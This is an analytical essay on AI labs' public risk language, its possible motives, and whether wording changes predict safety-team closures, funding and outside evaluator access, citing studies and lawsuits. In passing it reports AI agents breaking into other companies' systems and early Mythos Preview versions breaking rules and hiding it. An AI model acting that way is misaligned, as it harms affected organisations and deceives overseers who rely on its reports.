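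Belief explains the later softening less well. Models became much more capable between 2023 and 2025, while Altman's essays became calmer. In an interview just before OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct," though he had signed the extinction statement less than six months earlier. He may have changed his mind because the models were proving fairly obedient. Lovely thinks it would be a grave mistake to conclude from ChatGPT's obedience that anyone could control a superintelligence, but Altman could still have sincerely drawn that conclusion.

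Lovely attributes the labs' words to both belief and pressure. The founders began with strong hopes and fears about AI, and as their companies grew they had to deal with investors, lawyers and regulators. He wrote this in late 2024, and it fits the texts up to then. The labs became more outspoken in 2026, after AI agents had broken into another company's systems, as we would expect if their beliefs were sincere. Lovely's explanation would have led us to expect them to become even less outspoken as they approached the stock market.

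### Amodei's case for sober language

*The Adolescence of Technology*, which Amodei published in January 2026, is the fullest account by a lab leader of how people should talk about the danger from AI. He advised against "doomerism", meaning both the belief that disaster is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He wrote that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent when worry peaked in 2023 and 2024. They used "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. In his view, the backlash polarized the subject, and by 2025 many politicians were thinking about AI's opportunities rather than its risks.

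He argued that alarming language could provoke a backlash that blocks even modest rules, so someone who fears AI should describe the risks in a way that is "well equipped to survive changing tides". He also wanted writers to admit that the risks might never materialize, and governments to start with limited rules and wait for stronger evidence before imposing severe ones.

The advice also reflects a disagreement about misalignment. Some pessimists argue that training a model on many tasks will inevitably teach it to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Amodei thinks they mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. He wrote that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text and do not single-mindedly pursue one goal.

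He worried about stranger possibilities, such as a model deciding that people deserve to die because they eat animals, or concluding that it is playing a video game in which it must defeat everyone else. He considered misalignment a real risk but did not think theory alone could show it to be inevitable or even probable. The word "doom" would therefore misstate his view as well as put readers off.

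Amodei did not follow his own advice strictly. He opened the essay with a scene from a science fiction film, titled his section on misalignment with a line from another ("I'm sorry, Dave"), and wrote several times of AI exterminating humanity. He seems to object less to frightening words than to claims that go beyond the evidence. He also blamed the excesses of 2023 largely on social media, although he had signed that year's best-known statement about extinction. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that Amodei uses "doomerism" as a slur and creates a false balance between the two sides.

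It is unclear whether alarming language caused the backlash, since the United States also changed governments and faced new Chinese competition. There is some evidence that such language fails to persuade people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. It reports that, in tests on 1,063 people, concern rose more when messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health. Amodei's preferred subjects, such as biological weapons and misaligned models, are not much closer to most people's lives than extinction is.

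Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended calmer language in the same essay where he judged the world to be closer to real danger than in 2023. Calmer writing from Anthropic is therefore poor evidence that he is less afraid. His advice also fits the concrete forecast in his September essay. But a lawyer preparing the company's share sale might have preferred the same wording.

### Marketing

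Quartz called Amodei's January essay a "positioning statement" that presented Anthropic as the only company worrying publicly. It said the argument might be sincere but called the timing "marketing-grade" because Anthropic updated Claude the same day. AI companies release updates so often that the shared date is weak evidence of a marketing motive.

In September 2026, the Associated Press asked what the labs stood to gain from their warnings. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, thought they wanted to win over investors before their share sales. In Hürriyet Daily News' version of the story, *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), he says the largest labs are building "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors by presenting themselves as the safest investment. In ABC News' longer version, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on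 AI safety* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

Rolfes's explanation fits September 2026, when Anthropic was about to sell shares, but not 2025, when OpenAI was also seeking enormous sums and Altman's essays were at their most cheerful. Lovely objects more broadly that if talk of extinction helped to sell AI, the heads of the biggest technology companies should have joined in. By late 2024, Musk was the only one who had said explicitly that AI poses an existential risk. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for training AI, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped".

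This comparison is stronger evidence against a theory about the whole industry than against one about OpenAI or Anthropic. Nvidia and Amazon were already famous and profitable, whereas a young company has more to gain if people think its product will change the world.

The kinds of danger a lab describes are better evidence of its motives. Marketing could explain warnings about a model's abilities much more easily than warnings about its misbehavior. A bank might well pay for a model that is alarmingly good at finding security flaws, but it would be less eager to buy one that broke rules and tried to hide it. Anthropic reported that behavior in early versions of Mythos Preview.

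### Shaping regulation

Critics accuse the labs of using fear to influence regulation in two nearly opposite ways. Some think warnings about the future keep officials from regulating today's products. Others think the warnings are meant to bring in rules that only large labs can afford.

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, an organization that investigates automated decision-making, makes the first accusation. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with the American cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. In his view, AI executives do the reverse by drawing attention to enormous future harms, which makes present ones such as discrimination and deepfakes seem small and suggests that only the companies can control the technology.

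Kayser-Bril's main example is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In September 2023 she repeated the extinction statement in a speech and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril writes that a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. He thinks the executives more likely each saw the power of the extinction story than agreed in secret to tell it.

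Part of the record supports him, since OpenAI's founders did not want their proposed international agency to regulate products like their own. But his sequence of events does not show that the extinction statement changed von der Leyen's policy. The final AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to address systemic risks, so concern about future systems also brought the labs new duties.

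Kayser-Bril also complains that executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 ignored it. This is a fair criticism of Musk, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign the moratorium letter. At least one executive expected talk of danger to attract regulation rather than prevent it. Lovely recounts that in 2014 Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings, partly because of the impression they might make on lawmakers.

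David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, makes the second accusation. After Amodei and Altman called for pacing in September, he told them to slow down without asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks rejected both an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and a government approval process. He thought product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products do, was enough discipline. He also questioned the independence of METR, the evaluator Amodei had suggested.

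The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds the economic argument that an audit costs about the same regardless of a company's size, so a large lab can afford it more easily than a startup, while liability grows with the harm a product does. The columnist, Erick Erickson, discloses that Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of the piece at his request. The economic argument is generally sound, but a rule that applies only to the most capable models would exempt most startups.

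As Lovely notes, OpenAI, Google and Meta all fought California's 2024 bill, which applied to the most expensive models and was vetoed. If OpenAI had consistently wanted rules as a barrier to competitors, it should have welcomed the bill. OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023, for exemption from state rules in 2025 and for international coordination in 2026. Anthropic has asked for regulation more steadily, which fits both sincere concern and a wish to burden its rivals.

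### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the labs were "once again" talking about existential risk while neglecting dangers that exist now, such as AI in military systems that already kill people. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a similar, earlier complaint by the editors of *Nature*, who wrote in 2023 that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

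Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether stories about existential risk from AI make people care less about its present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from February to June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

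In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

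As intended, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The next table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms. A negative number would suggest that the headlines distracted people from those harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
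|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the 0.18-point increase was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. The 0.42-point drop, the only result that supports the critics, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in that experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

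This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make ordinary people indifferent to bias or job losses. But it doesn't test Kayser-Bril's argument, which is about politicians. A survey participant can rate two dangers highly, but a parliament that spends a month on one bill has a month less for another. Five headlines also can't reproduce years of press coverage. To test the claim about politicians, researchers would have to track how legislators spend their time, what bills contain or how research money is allocated.

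### Adaptation to the government

OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House is the clearest case of a lab adapting its language to a new government. But the change of government cannot explain how the softening began, because Altman made his reassuring remark in November 2023 and published "The Intelligence Age" in September 2024, before Trump won the election.

The warnings of 2026 are even harder to explain as companies repeating what the government wanted to hear. ABC News reports that Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China, and Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Companies still chose that moment to tell the United Nations that AI might endanger everyone.

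The labs may have been preparing for the next set of politicians. The Associated Press suggested that they had political goals for the November midterm elections, in which the Democrats won back control of Congress. But if an alarming statement can count as adapting to the opposition and a mild one as adapting to the president, this explanation can't predict which kind of statement a lab will make. It is most useful for documents addressed to a particular office, where the reader's preferences are known in advance.

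### Legal caution

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the nonprofits asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and also argue that the companies have created a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms the public's health or comfort.

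The nonprofits suing the labs use executives' own words as evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint quotes Amodei's 25 percent estimate from 2025 and Altman's flippant remark from 2015 about the end of the world.

The nonprofits' complaint calls five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the deployment of systems that pose catastrophic risks or can escape their developers' control. The labs had used nearly all of these terms themselves before the plaintiffs turned them into accusations. Public Citizen, one of the plaintiffs, announced the suit in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), with a headline about bioweapons and cyberattacks that does not mention extinction.

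By mid-November no court had ruled, so nobody knows how much the warnings will hurt the labs in court. An old warning makes it harder for a company to argue that it could not have foreseen a danger. But the plaintiffs also cite actual intrusions by AI agents, and would probably have had grounds to sue without the quotations. They also sued Meta, although its leaders had mostly dismissed existential risk, so a company could not avoid this suit by keeping quiet.

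Reassuring words carry legal risks too. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June for allegedly misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. Even proposing a remedy can be risky. Nine days after Amodei's September essay, Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating a slowdown, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers.

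A cautious lawyer would therefore want a lab to promise neither safety nor disaster, and to define its terms narrowly. Anthropic's prospectus, which lists dangers at great length, and its safety framework, which expressly avoids adopting any legal definition of catastrophic risk, both fit this advice. The executives' speeches and essays do not fit it. Altman and Amodei gave some of their starkest warnings in September 2026, three months after Florida had sued OpenAI and shortly before Anthropic sold shares. If the November suit changes how executives speak, their essays and interviews should become more guarded while the warnings to investors stay as long as before, but three weeks of statements are too few to tell.

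## How could one test whether words predict conduct?

If labs write what they believe or plan, a change in their wording should help outsiders predict what they will do next. One example can't establish that wording predicts conduct. A lab might drop the word "existential" in March and close a safety team in June, but companies edit documents and reorganize teams so often that some of these events will fall close together by chance.

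Wording predicts conduct only if the wording changes first and conduct then changes more often than it does at other times. The link must also remain after researchers allow for anything that could have caused both changes.

The test should order changes by when outsiders could have learned of them. A lab may decide in January to close a team, publish milder wording in March and announce the closure in June. The new wording did not cause the closure, but it gave outsiders three months' warning. If the lab had published the new wording after announcing the closure, it would have come too late to warn anyone.

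People easily forget to compare the period before a closure with other times. Someone who hears about a closure may look back and find a change in wording, but few people keep a list of wording changes that weren't followed by a closure.

The hardest problem is common causes, events that change both a lab's words and its conduct. An election can lead a lab to soften its language and cut work that the new government dislikes. In a restructuring, new managers may rewrite documents and rearrange teams. A more capable model may lead a lab to adopt both graver language and stricter release rules. Someone who already knew about the event might learn nothing more about the lab's conduct from its wording. To control for a change of government, researchers could compare labs in the same half-year, when all of them faced the same government but only some had changed their wording.

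### Cheap talk, costly signals and decoupling

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker faces no penalty when it proves false or when the speaker fails to act on it. Cheap talk can still be informative, as when a friend with no reason to mislead you gives you directions. But Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that it becomes less informative as the interests of speaker and listener diverge, until, in the summary given by *The Confidence Game* (2026), it is mere "babbling". Labs and the public both want to avoid a catastrophe, but a lab may gain if officials or investors misjudge the danger. If the labs' terms are cheap talk, they should predict conduct weakly, and most weakly where the lab has the most to gain from the reader's reaction.

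A costly signal is more credible because a dishonest speaker would lose too much by faking it. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) describes Michael Spence's theory, in which a student may sensibly earn a degree in a field they will never work in, because finishing it proves an ability that others can't fake. Sometimes the speaker loses something only if they break a promise. Political scientists call this "tying hands", and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) gives the example of a government that makes a public commitment so that audiences at home and abroad will hold it to account. A lab takes an immediate loss when it delays a finished model, and it ties its hands when it publishes a safety framework under California's law. Changes in frameworks should therefore predict conduct better than changes in essays do.

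*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives a reason to expect no link between a lab's words and its conduct. It argues that organizations adopt formal structures partly because society considers them proper, which brings legitimacy and resources. To keep that legitimacy, organizations "decouple" these structures from their daily work. A lab might publish a framework because governments and customers expect one, while its engineers carry on as before. The framework's wording would then change in response to new laws and rivals' documents, and the timing of those changes would not match changes in the lab's conduct. The lab could even delete a promise it had never kept without changing what it did.

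Zhu considered two explanations for why companies fail to announce some changes, decoupling and "structural secrecy". Structural secrecy, a term from Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, means that specialization prevents anyone in an organization from seeing the whole. It would cause companies to omit some changes from announcements, but not unfavorable ones in particular. Zhu found that companies were more likely to omit changes that weakened a commitment, which fits decoupling better. But Zhu compared what companies wrote with what they announced, and did not examine what they did.

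Words might also change conduct. *Walk the Talk?* (Reppmann, Maibaum and colleagues) finds that companies' talk about sustainability can lead to later action, though too much talk can inhibit it. Staff at a lab might use a published promise to argue for more funding, so action would follow the words after a delay.

### A study that someone could run

Researchers would first collect every dated version of each document and compare essays only with essays and frameworks only with frameworks. They would need to keep their own copies because a list of official versions would miss some edits. Zhu found nine cases in which a company changed a file's text but kept the same web address or version label.

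Next they would write a rule for what counts as a retreat in wording, and publish it before looking at any outcomes. For example, a new version might count as a retreat if it removes every reference to extinction or existential risk, or raises the amount of harm a definition requires. The rule must also cover unclear cases, such as a change from "catastrophic risk" to "severe harm" when the figures stay about the same.

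A test must also say whether to count a word's uses or measure its share of the text, because the two can move in opposite directions. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) found that between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, passages about actual use of AI became 3.3 times as common in company filings, while the share of all AI passages that described actual use fell by about half.

Different people, who had not seen the wording, would then record what each lab did, because someone who knows that a lab has softened its language may be quicker to call a routine reorganization a closure. The people recording conduct would need evidence from outside the lab's safety documents, such as release dates, court records and former employees' accounts. Otherwise the study would only compare some of the lab's statements with others.

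Finally, the researchers would fix a time window, such as six months. Without one, they could keep extending the search after each retreat until they found a closure. They should also check whether closures tend to come before retreats.

### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe 40 half-years at several imaginary labs, 10 of which began with a retreat in wording.

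| | Team closure within six months | No closure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retreat in wording | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| No retreat | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 18 | 22 | 40 |

Closures followed 60 percent of the retreats and occurred in 40 percent of the other half-years. The gap of 20 percentage points looks large.

Suppose that wording had nothing to do with closures. The 18 closures would then fall at random among the 40 half-years, as if someone had written "closure" on 18 of 40 cards, shuffled them and dealt ten. On average, 4.5 of those ten cards would say "closure". The chance of getting exactly k is

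P(k) = C(18, k) × C(22, 10 − k) ÷ C(40, 10)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For six closures this is 18,564 × 7,315 ÷ 847,660,528, or 16.0 percent. Seven closures add 5.8 percent, eight add 1.2, and nine or ten add 0.1. The total is 23.1 percent, so nearly one deal in four would produce six or more closures even though wording made no difference. Researchers usually want this figure to be below 5 percent. With the same totals, closures would have had to follow eight of the ten retreats.

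The data don't rule out a link either. The standard error of the gap is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 10 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 30), or about 18 points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −15 to +55 points, so wording could be a strong warning of a retreat or no warning at all. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 20 points, researchers would need about 65 retreats and nearly 200 other half-years.

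Real labs can't supply that many from their safety frameworks. In Zhu's collection, only seven of the twelve companies had published more than one labelled version, and those seven had made 19 revisions in total. Several revisions by one lab under the same managers are also less informative than the same number from separate labs.

### What climate researchers found

Climate researchers have tested a similar question with far more data, because they can match thousands of companies' annual reports to yearly emissions figures. *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions* (Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, 2024) measured how vague companies' promises were. The team trained a language model, ClimateBERT, on about two million paragraphs of climate-related text, then applied it to 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020 by companies in a global stock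 index. Their cheap talk index is the share of a report's climate commitments that are not specific.

In slides on the study, Bingler and colleagues conclude that "cheap talkers increase emissions more". Their regressions support this only for 2017 to 2020, when the coefficient linking the index to growth in total emissions was 0.32 (p < 0.001). For the whole period it was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.86). They also compared the index with the change in emissions in the same year, so the result doesn't show that the vague promises came before the growth in emissions.

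From 2017 to 2020, companies with vaguer promises did have more environmental controversies in the news the following year (p = 0.01). But companies with more controversies also made vaguer promises in the same year, perhaps to repair their reputations. Bad news may therefore lead to vague promises as well as follow them.

Grenestam (2022), in *Walking the talk?*, tested whether companies wrote more about emissions before or after their emissions changed, using 141 large companies in the EU's carbon market from 2013 to 2019. The share of emissions-related words in their reports rose by about 30 percent, and companies that emitted more also wrote more about emissions. But when a company increased its own share of such words, Grenestam generally found no reliable change in its emissions before or afterward. The exception was utilities, which cut their emissions and then wrote more about them,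 a pattern he calls "bragging". A study of the labs should likewise compare each lab with its own past, since a lab that always writes a lot about danger may differ from the others in many ways.

Specific promises were better predictors. In *Corporate Green Pledges*, Bauer, Huber and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to search 44,605 news items for new, clear and actionable commitments by American companies to cut emissions. Five years after making a pledge, companies emitted about 14 percent less than companies that had made none. In a 2024 version of the paper, Bauer and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups before the pledge, so the pledges did not simply describe a decline already under way. They call the relationship "akin to Granger causality", the economists' term for when one series helps to forecast another. The pledges may not have caused the cuts, since a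 company may have planned them for years before announcing them.

Even with a careful definition, two people who classified the same 500 articles scored only 0.43 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Coders might find it just as hard to agree on what counts as a retreat in a lab's wording.

Other studies also suggest that the kind of talk matters. *Are corporate climate efforts genuine?* (Coen, Herman and Pegram, 2022) analyzed 725 sustainability reports and found that talk about operational improvements predicted better climate performance, while many commitments were little more than "greenwashing". *Do firms walk the climate talk?* (Dzieliński, Eugster and colleagues, 2022, revised 2026) studied conference calls with investors at 4,921 companies. Managers who talked about climate more than their company's characteristics would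 explain tended to cut emissions later, and the link was strongest for unscripted answers to questions. By analogy, lab leaders' interviews may be worth coding as well as their essays, though jokes and slips make interviews harder to interpret.

These results are a reason to code the labs' promises as well as their terms for risk. A climate pledge names what researchers later measure, whereas the word "existential" doesn't refer to any team, budget or release date. The word's link to conduct is therefore probably weaker, and would be harder to detect with a dozen companies than the climate link was with thousands.

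### Has anyone tested the AI labs?

Nobody seems to have published such a test on frontier labs. Zhu has done much of the work on the documents, with dated versions and fixed coding rules. The closest work on conduct, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored 16 companies on the promises they had made to the Biden administration. It split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and two researchers scored every company separately. They agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The average company met 53 percent of the indicators, and OpenAI did best with 83 percent.

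Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, using information up to the end of 2024, so they can't show whether conduct changed after wording did. They also relied on what companies had published about themselves, and gave no point where they found no evidence. OpenAI got no point for empowering its trust and safety teams, but neither did any other company except Google and Inflection. A zero could mean that a company had a weak team or had published too little about a strong one.

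Changes in frameworks raise the same difficulty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that a weaker text may reflect a change in what a company discloses rather than in what it does. Researchers could repeat scoring like that of Wang and colleagues every six months, using outside evidence, and match the results to Zhu's versions. With 19 revisions so far, they could detect only a very strong link, so they would learn more at first from studying individual cases closely.

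## Do changes in wording precede changes in safety funding and teams?

Changes in wording sometimes come first, but outsiders could not have used them to predict what a lab would do next. Labs have both created and closed safety teams after adopting milder wording, and have both kept and broken promises after adopting graver wording. Most of the evidence is about OpenAI, because journalists have covered its reorganizations closely and its nonprofit parent has to file a public tax form every year.

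### Superalignment

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), such systems might arrive within the decade and could cause human extinction, and the company had no way to stop one from "going rogue". OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years.

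The team planned to build an AI system that could do safety research about as well as a person, then use far more computing power to expand that work. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

OpenAI used graver wording in its February and May essays about existential risk, before it formed the new team in July. A prediction that OpenAI would act on those essays would have been correct, although the team was partly made up of researchers from an existing one.

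But OpenAI did not keep the promise, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received close to 20 percent, and that the company's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One of them said nobody had defined how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for the first three years and most of the total in the fourth.

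Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023. Under the most generous reading, safety research would get 20 units every year, and under the second it would get 5. The promise covered only what OpenAI had secured "to date", so neither amount would increase as OpenAI added computing power. If OpenAI's total doubled every year, it would reach 800 units in the fourth year, and safety research's share would be 2.5 percent under the first reading and 0.6 percent under the second. Under the third reading, nobody could have shown that OpenAI had broken its promise until the four years were nearly over.

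OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem, not expressly to this one team, and it expected other teams to contribute. It might have argued that their work counted toward the promise, but it did not respond to Kahn's questions.

The team lasted ten months. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Altman, who returned within days. Five of Kahn's sources said the team found it harder to get chips after that, while another said the problem had existed from the start. Sutskever never went back to work at OpenAI, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share of chips.

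In mid-May 2024 OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure, and Leike resigned two days later. OpenAI then closed the Superalignment team and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Brockman thanked him and described an approach that relied more on testing the models OpenAI was building and less on theories about controlling future ones.

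OpenAI's documents became milder only after it closed the team. Its safety framework of December 2023 expressly included existential risk, and the sentence about human extinction was still on its website in June 2024, a month after the closure. OpenAI published its new view of artificial general intelligence as a gradual development in March 2025, ten months after Altman and Brockman had described a similar approach. In April 2025, it replaced "catastrophic risk" with "severe harm".

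The best candidate for an early warning is Sam Altman's remark in November 2023 that he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct". But he said this in an interview, about six months before OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, and the dispute on OpenAI's board explains the team's decline much better.

In October 2024, OpenAI closed a second team, AGI Readiness, which had advised the company on whether it and the rest of the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI). This closure did follow milder wording, because Altman had posted his optimistic essay "The Intelligence Age" a month earlier. However, two days after the essay, he announced a new group, the mission alignment team. Safety staff had also been leaving for months by then. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported in August that nearly half of those working on AGI safety had gone.

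### The word "safely" in OpenAI's tax forms

American nonprofits must describe their mission on an annual tax form. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects OpenAI's descriptions from its forms for 2016 to 2024. The table shows what they contain about safety.

| Tax year | Wording about safety in the mission |
|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | OpenAI wants to "help the world build safe AI technology" |
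| 2021 | Its goal is to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022–2023 | As in 2021, and it will build AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | None. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity" |

OpenAI removed every reference to safety from the mission line in its form for 2024. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that every earlier form included "safely". The wordings she lists show that word only for 2022 and 2023, though all the earlier ones include "safe".

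The tax year is a misleading date for the deletion of "safely". Altman signed the 2024 form, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, on November 17, 2025. Outsiders could not have seen the new wording until 18 months after the Superalignment team closed and 13 months after AGI Readiness did, so the deletion could not have warned them about either closure. OpenAI had until November 2024 to file the form for 2023, which still includes "safely", so it may well have been using the word after both teams had closed.

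The removal of "safely" from the mission line on OpenAI's 2024 tax form is also weaker evidence of a changed attitude to safety than it looks. OpenAI's 2018 Charter already stated the mission without "safely", although it also promised safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence. The company had therefore used one mission in public and another on its tax forms for years. The 2024 form also still refers to AI "that safely benefits humanity", in a passage about the Safety and Security Committee that OpenAI set up in May 2024, the month it closed Superalignment. Most likely, someone replaced the old mission line with the public one and left the rest of the form alone.

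OpenAI's restructuring probably explains when it reworded its mission. In late 2024 investors provided $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company. It completed the restructuring in October 2025, weeks before Altman signed the form. Gioino quotes OpenAI as saying that it changed the words "to serve the same goal".

In *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, Ebrahim, who first noticed the deletion, connects it to OpenAI's growing focus on profit. He adds, in a passage Gioino quotes, that OpenAI's boards will be hard to hold accountable for safety if the mission doesn't mention safety. That concern applies whatever the motive for the deletion was. Willison notes that the tax authority can use the mission statement to judge whether a nonprofit is keeping to its mission, so the deletion may matter legally even if it doesn't help predict what OpenAI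 will do.

### Two reorganizations in 2026

Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had closed the group Altman announced in September 2024. Its seven employees moved to other teams, and its head, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". This looks like the best case for treating a change in wording as a warning of changes to safety teams, because the closure came within about three months of the tax form.

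But the team's purpose was to promote OpenAI's publicly stated mission, which had not changed. *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) describes the closure as part of a wider effort to spread work on safety and the mission across the company. The restructuring also came before both the form and the closure, and could have led to each separately.

Whether this case counts as a successful prediction depends on the definition of a retreat. If a retreat means removing references to extinction or existential risk, the tax form doesn't qualify, because its mission line never had any. A broader definition that also covered removing the word "safe" would include it. Someone who chose the definition after learning of the closure could get either result.

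The other reorganization is disputed. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The company reportedly divided the team's work among existing teams to streamline before its share sale. On August 18 an OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to one head, Saachi Jain. Both accounts might describe the same arrangement if OpenAI moved the specialists into separate groups but kept one person in charge of them.

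If the Financial Times was right, OpenAI adopted graver wording before it broke up the team. In June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki proposed an international body to "reduce catastrophic risk", after a year in which OpenAI had mostly used milder terms. News that OpenAI was rewriting the team's main document, the Preparedness Framework, came in August, after the reported breakup.

### New money, teams and outside assessors

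OpenAI also spent more on outside safety research after it removed "safely" from the form. In February 2026 it committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute created to fund independent research. Its nonprofit parent gave about the same amount in grants for all purposes in 2024, $7.6 million, up from $2.6 million in 2023.

In March, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, promised to invest at least $1 billion within twelve months as the first part of a $25 billion pledge, according to OpenAI's survey answers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The $1 billion is more than 130 times the foundation's grants for 2024. The pledge covers health and "AI resilience", which includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba moved to the foundation to run the resilience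 work.

The survey answers don't show how the money is split between health and resilience, so anywhere from a small fraction to most of it could go toward preventing a catastrophe. One project that OpenAI cites is a youth AI safety institute run by Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents. Anyone who tracked only the word "safety" could miss the program, because it is called "resilience".

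The restructuring that probably led to the deletion also left the foundation with 26 percent of the company, the source of its new wealth. The same event may therefore have both removed a safety word and funded more safety research. Anyone who took the missing word as a sign of coming cuts would have been wrong about the grants.

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted its gravest definition of catastrophic risk and dropped its commitment to pause. In March it combined and expanded three research teams to form the Anthropic Institute, led by cofounder Jack Clark. In June the institute published *When AI builds itself*, which warned about losing control. The change in organization therefore preceded the June warning, but followed the February change in definition.

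Access for outside assessors is the clearest case of a lab's words preceding matching action. In September 2026 Amodei promised evaluators access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff, and Altman soon said OpenAI would provide the same. In October Anthropic gave such access to six people from METR. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information or delay publication.

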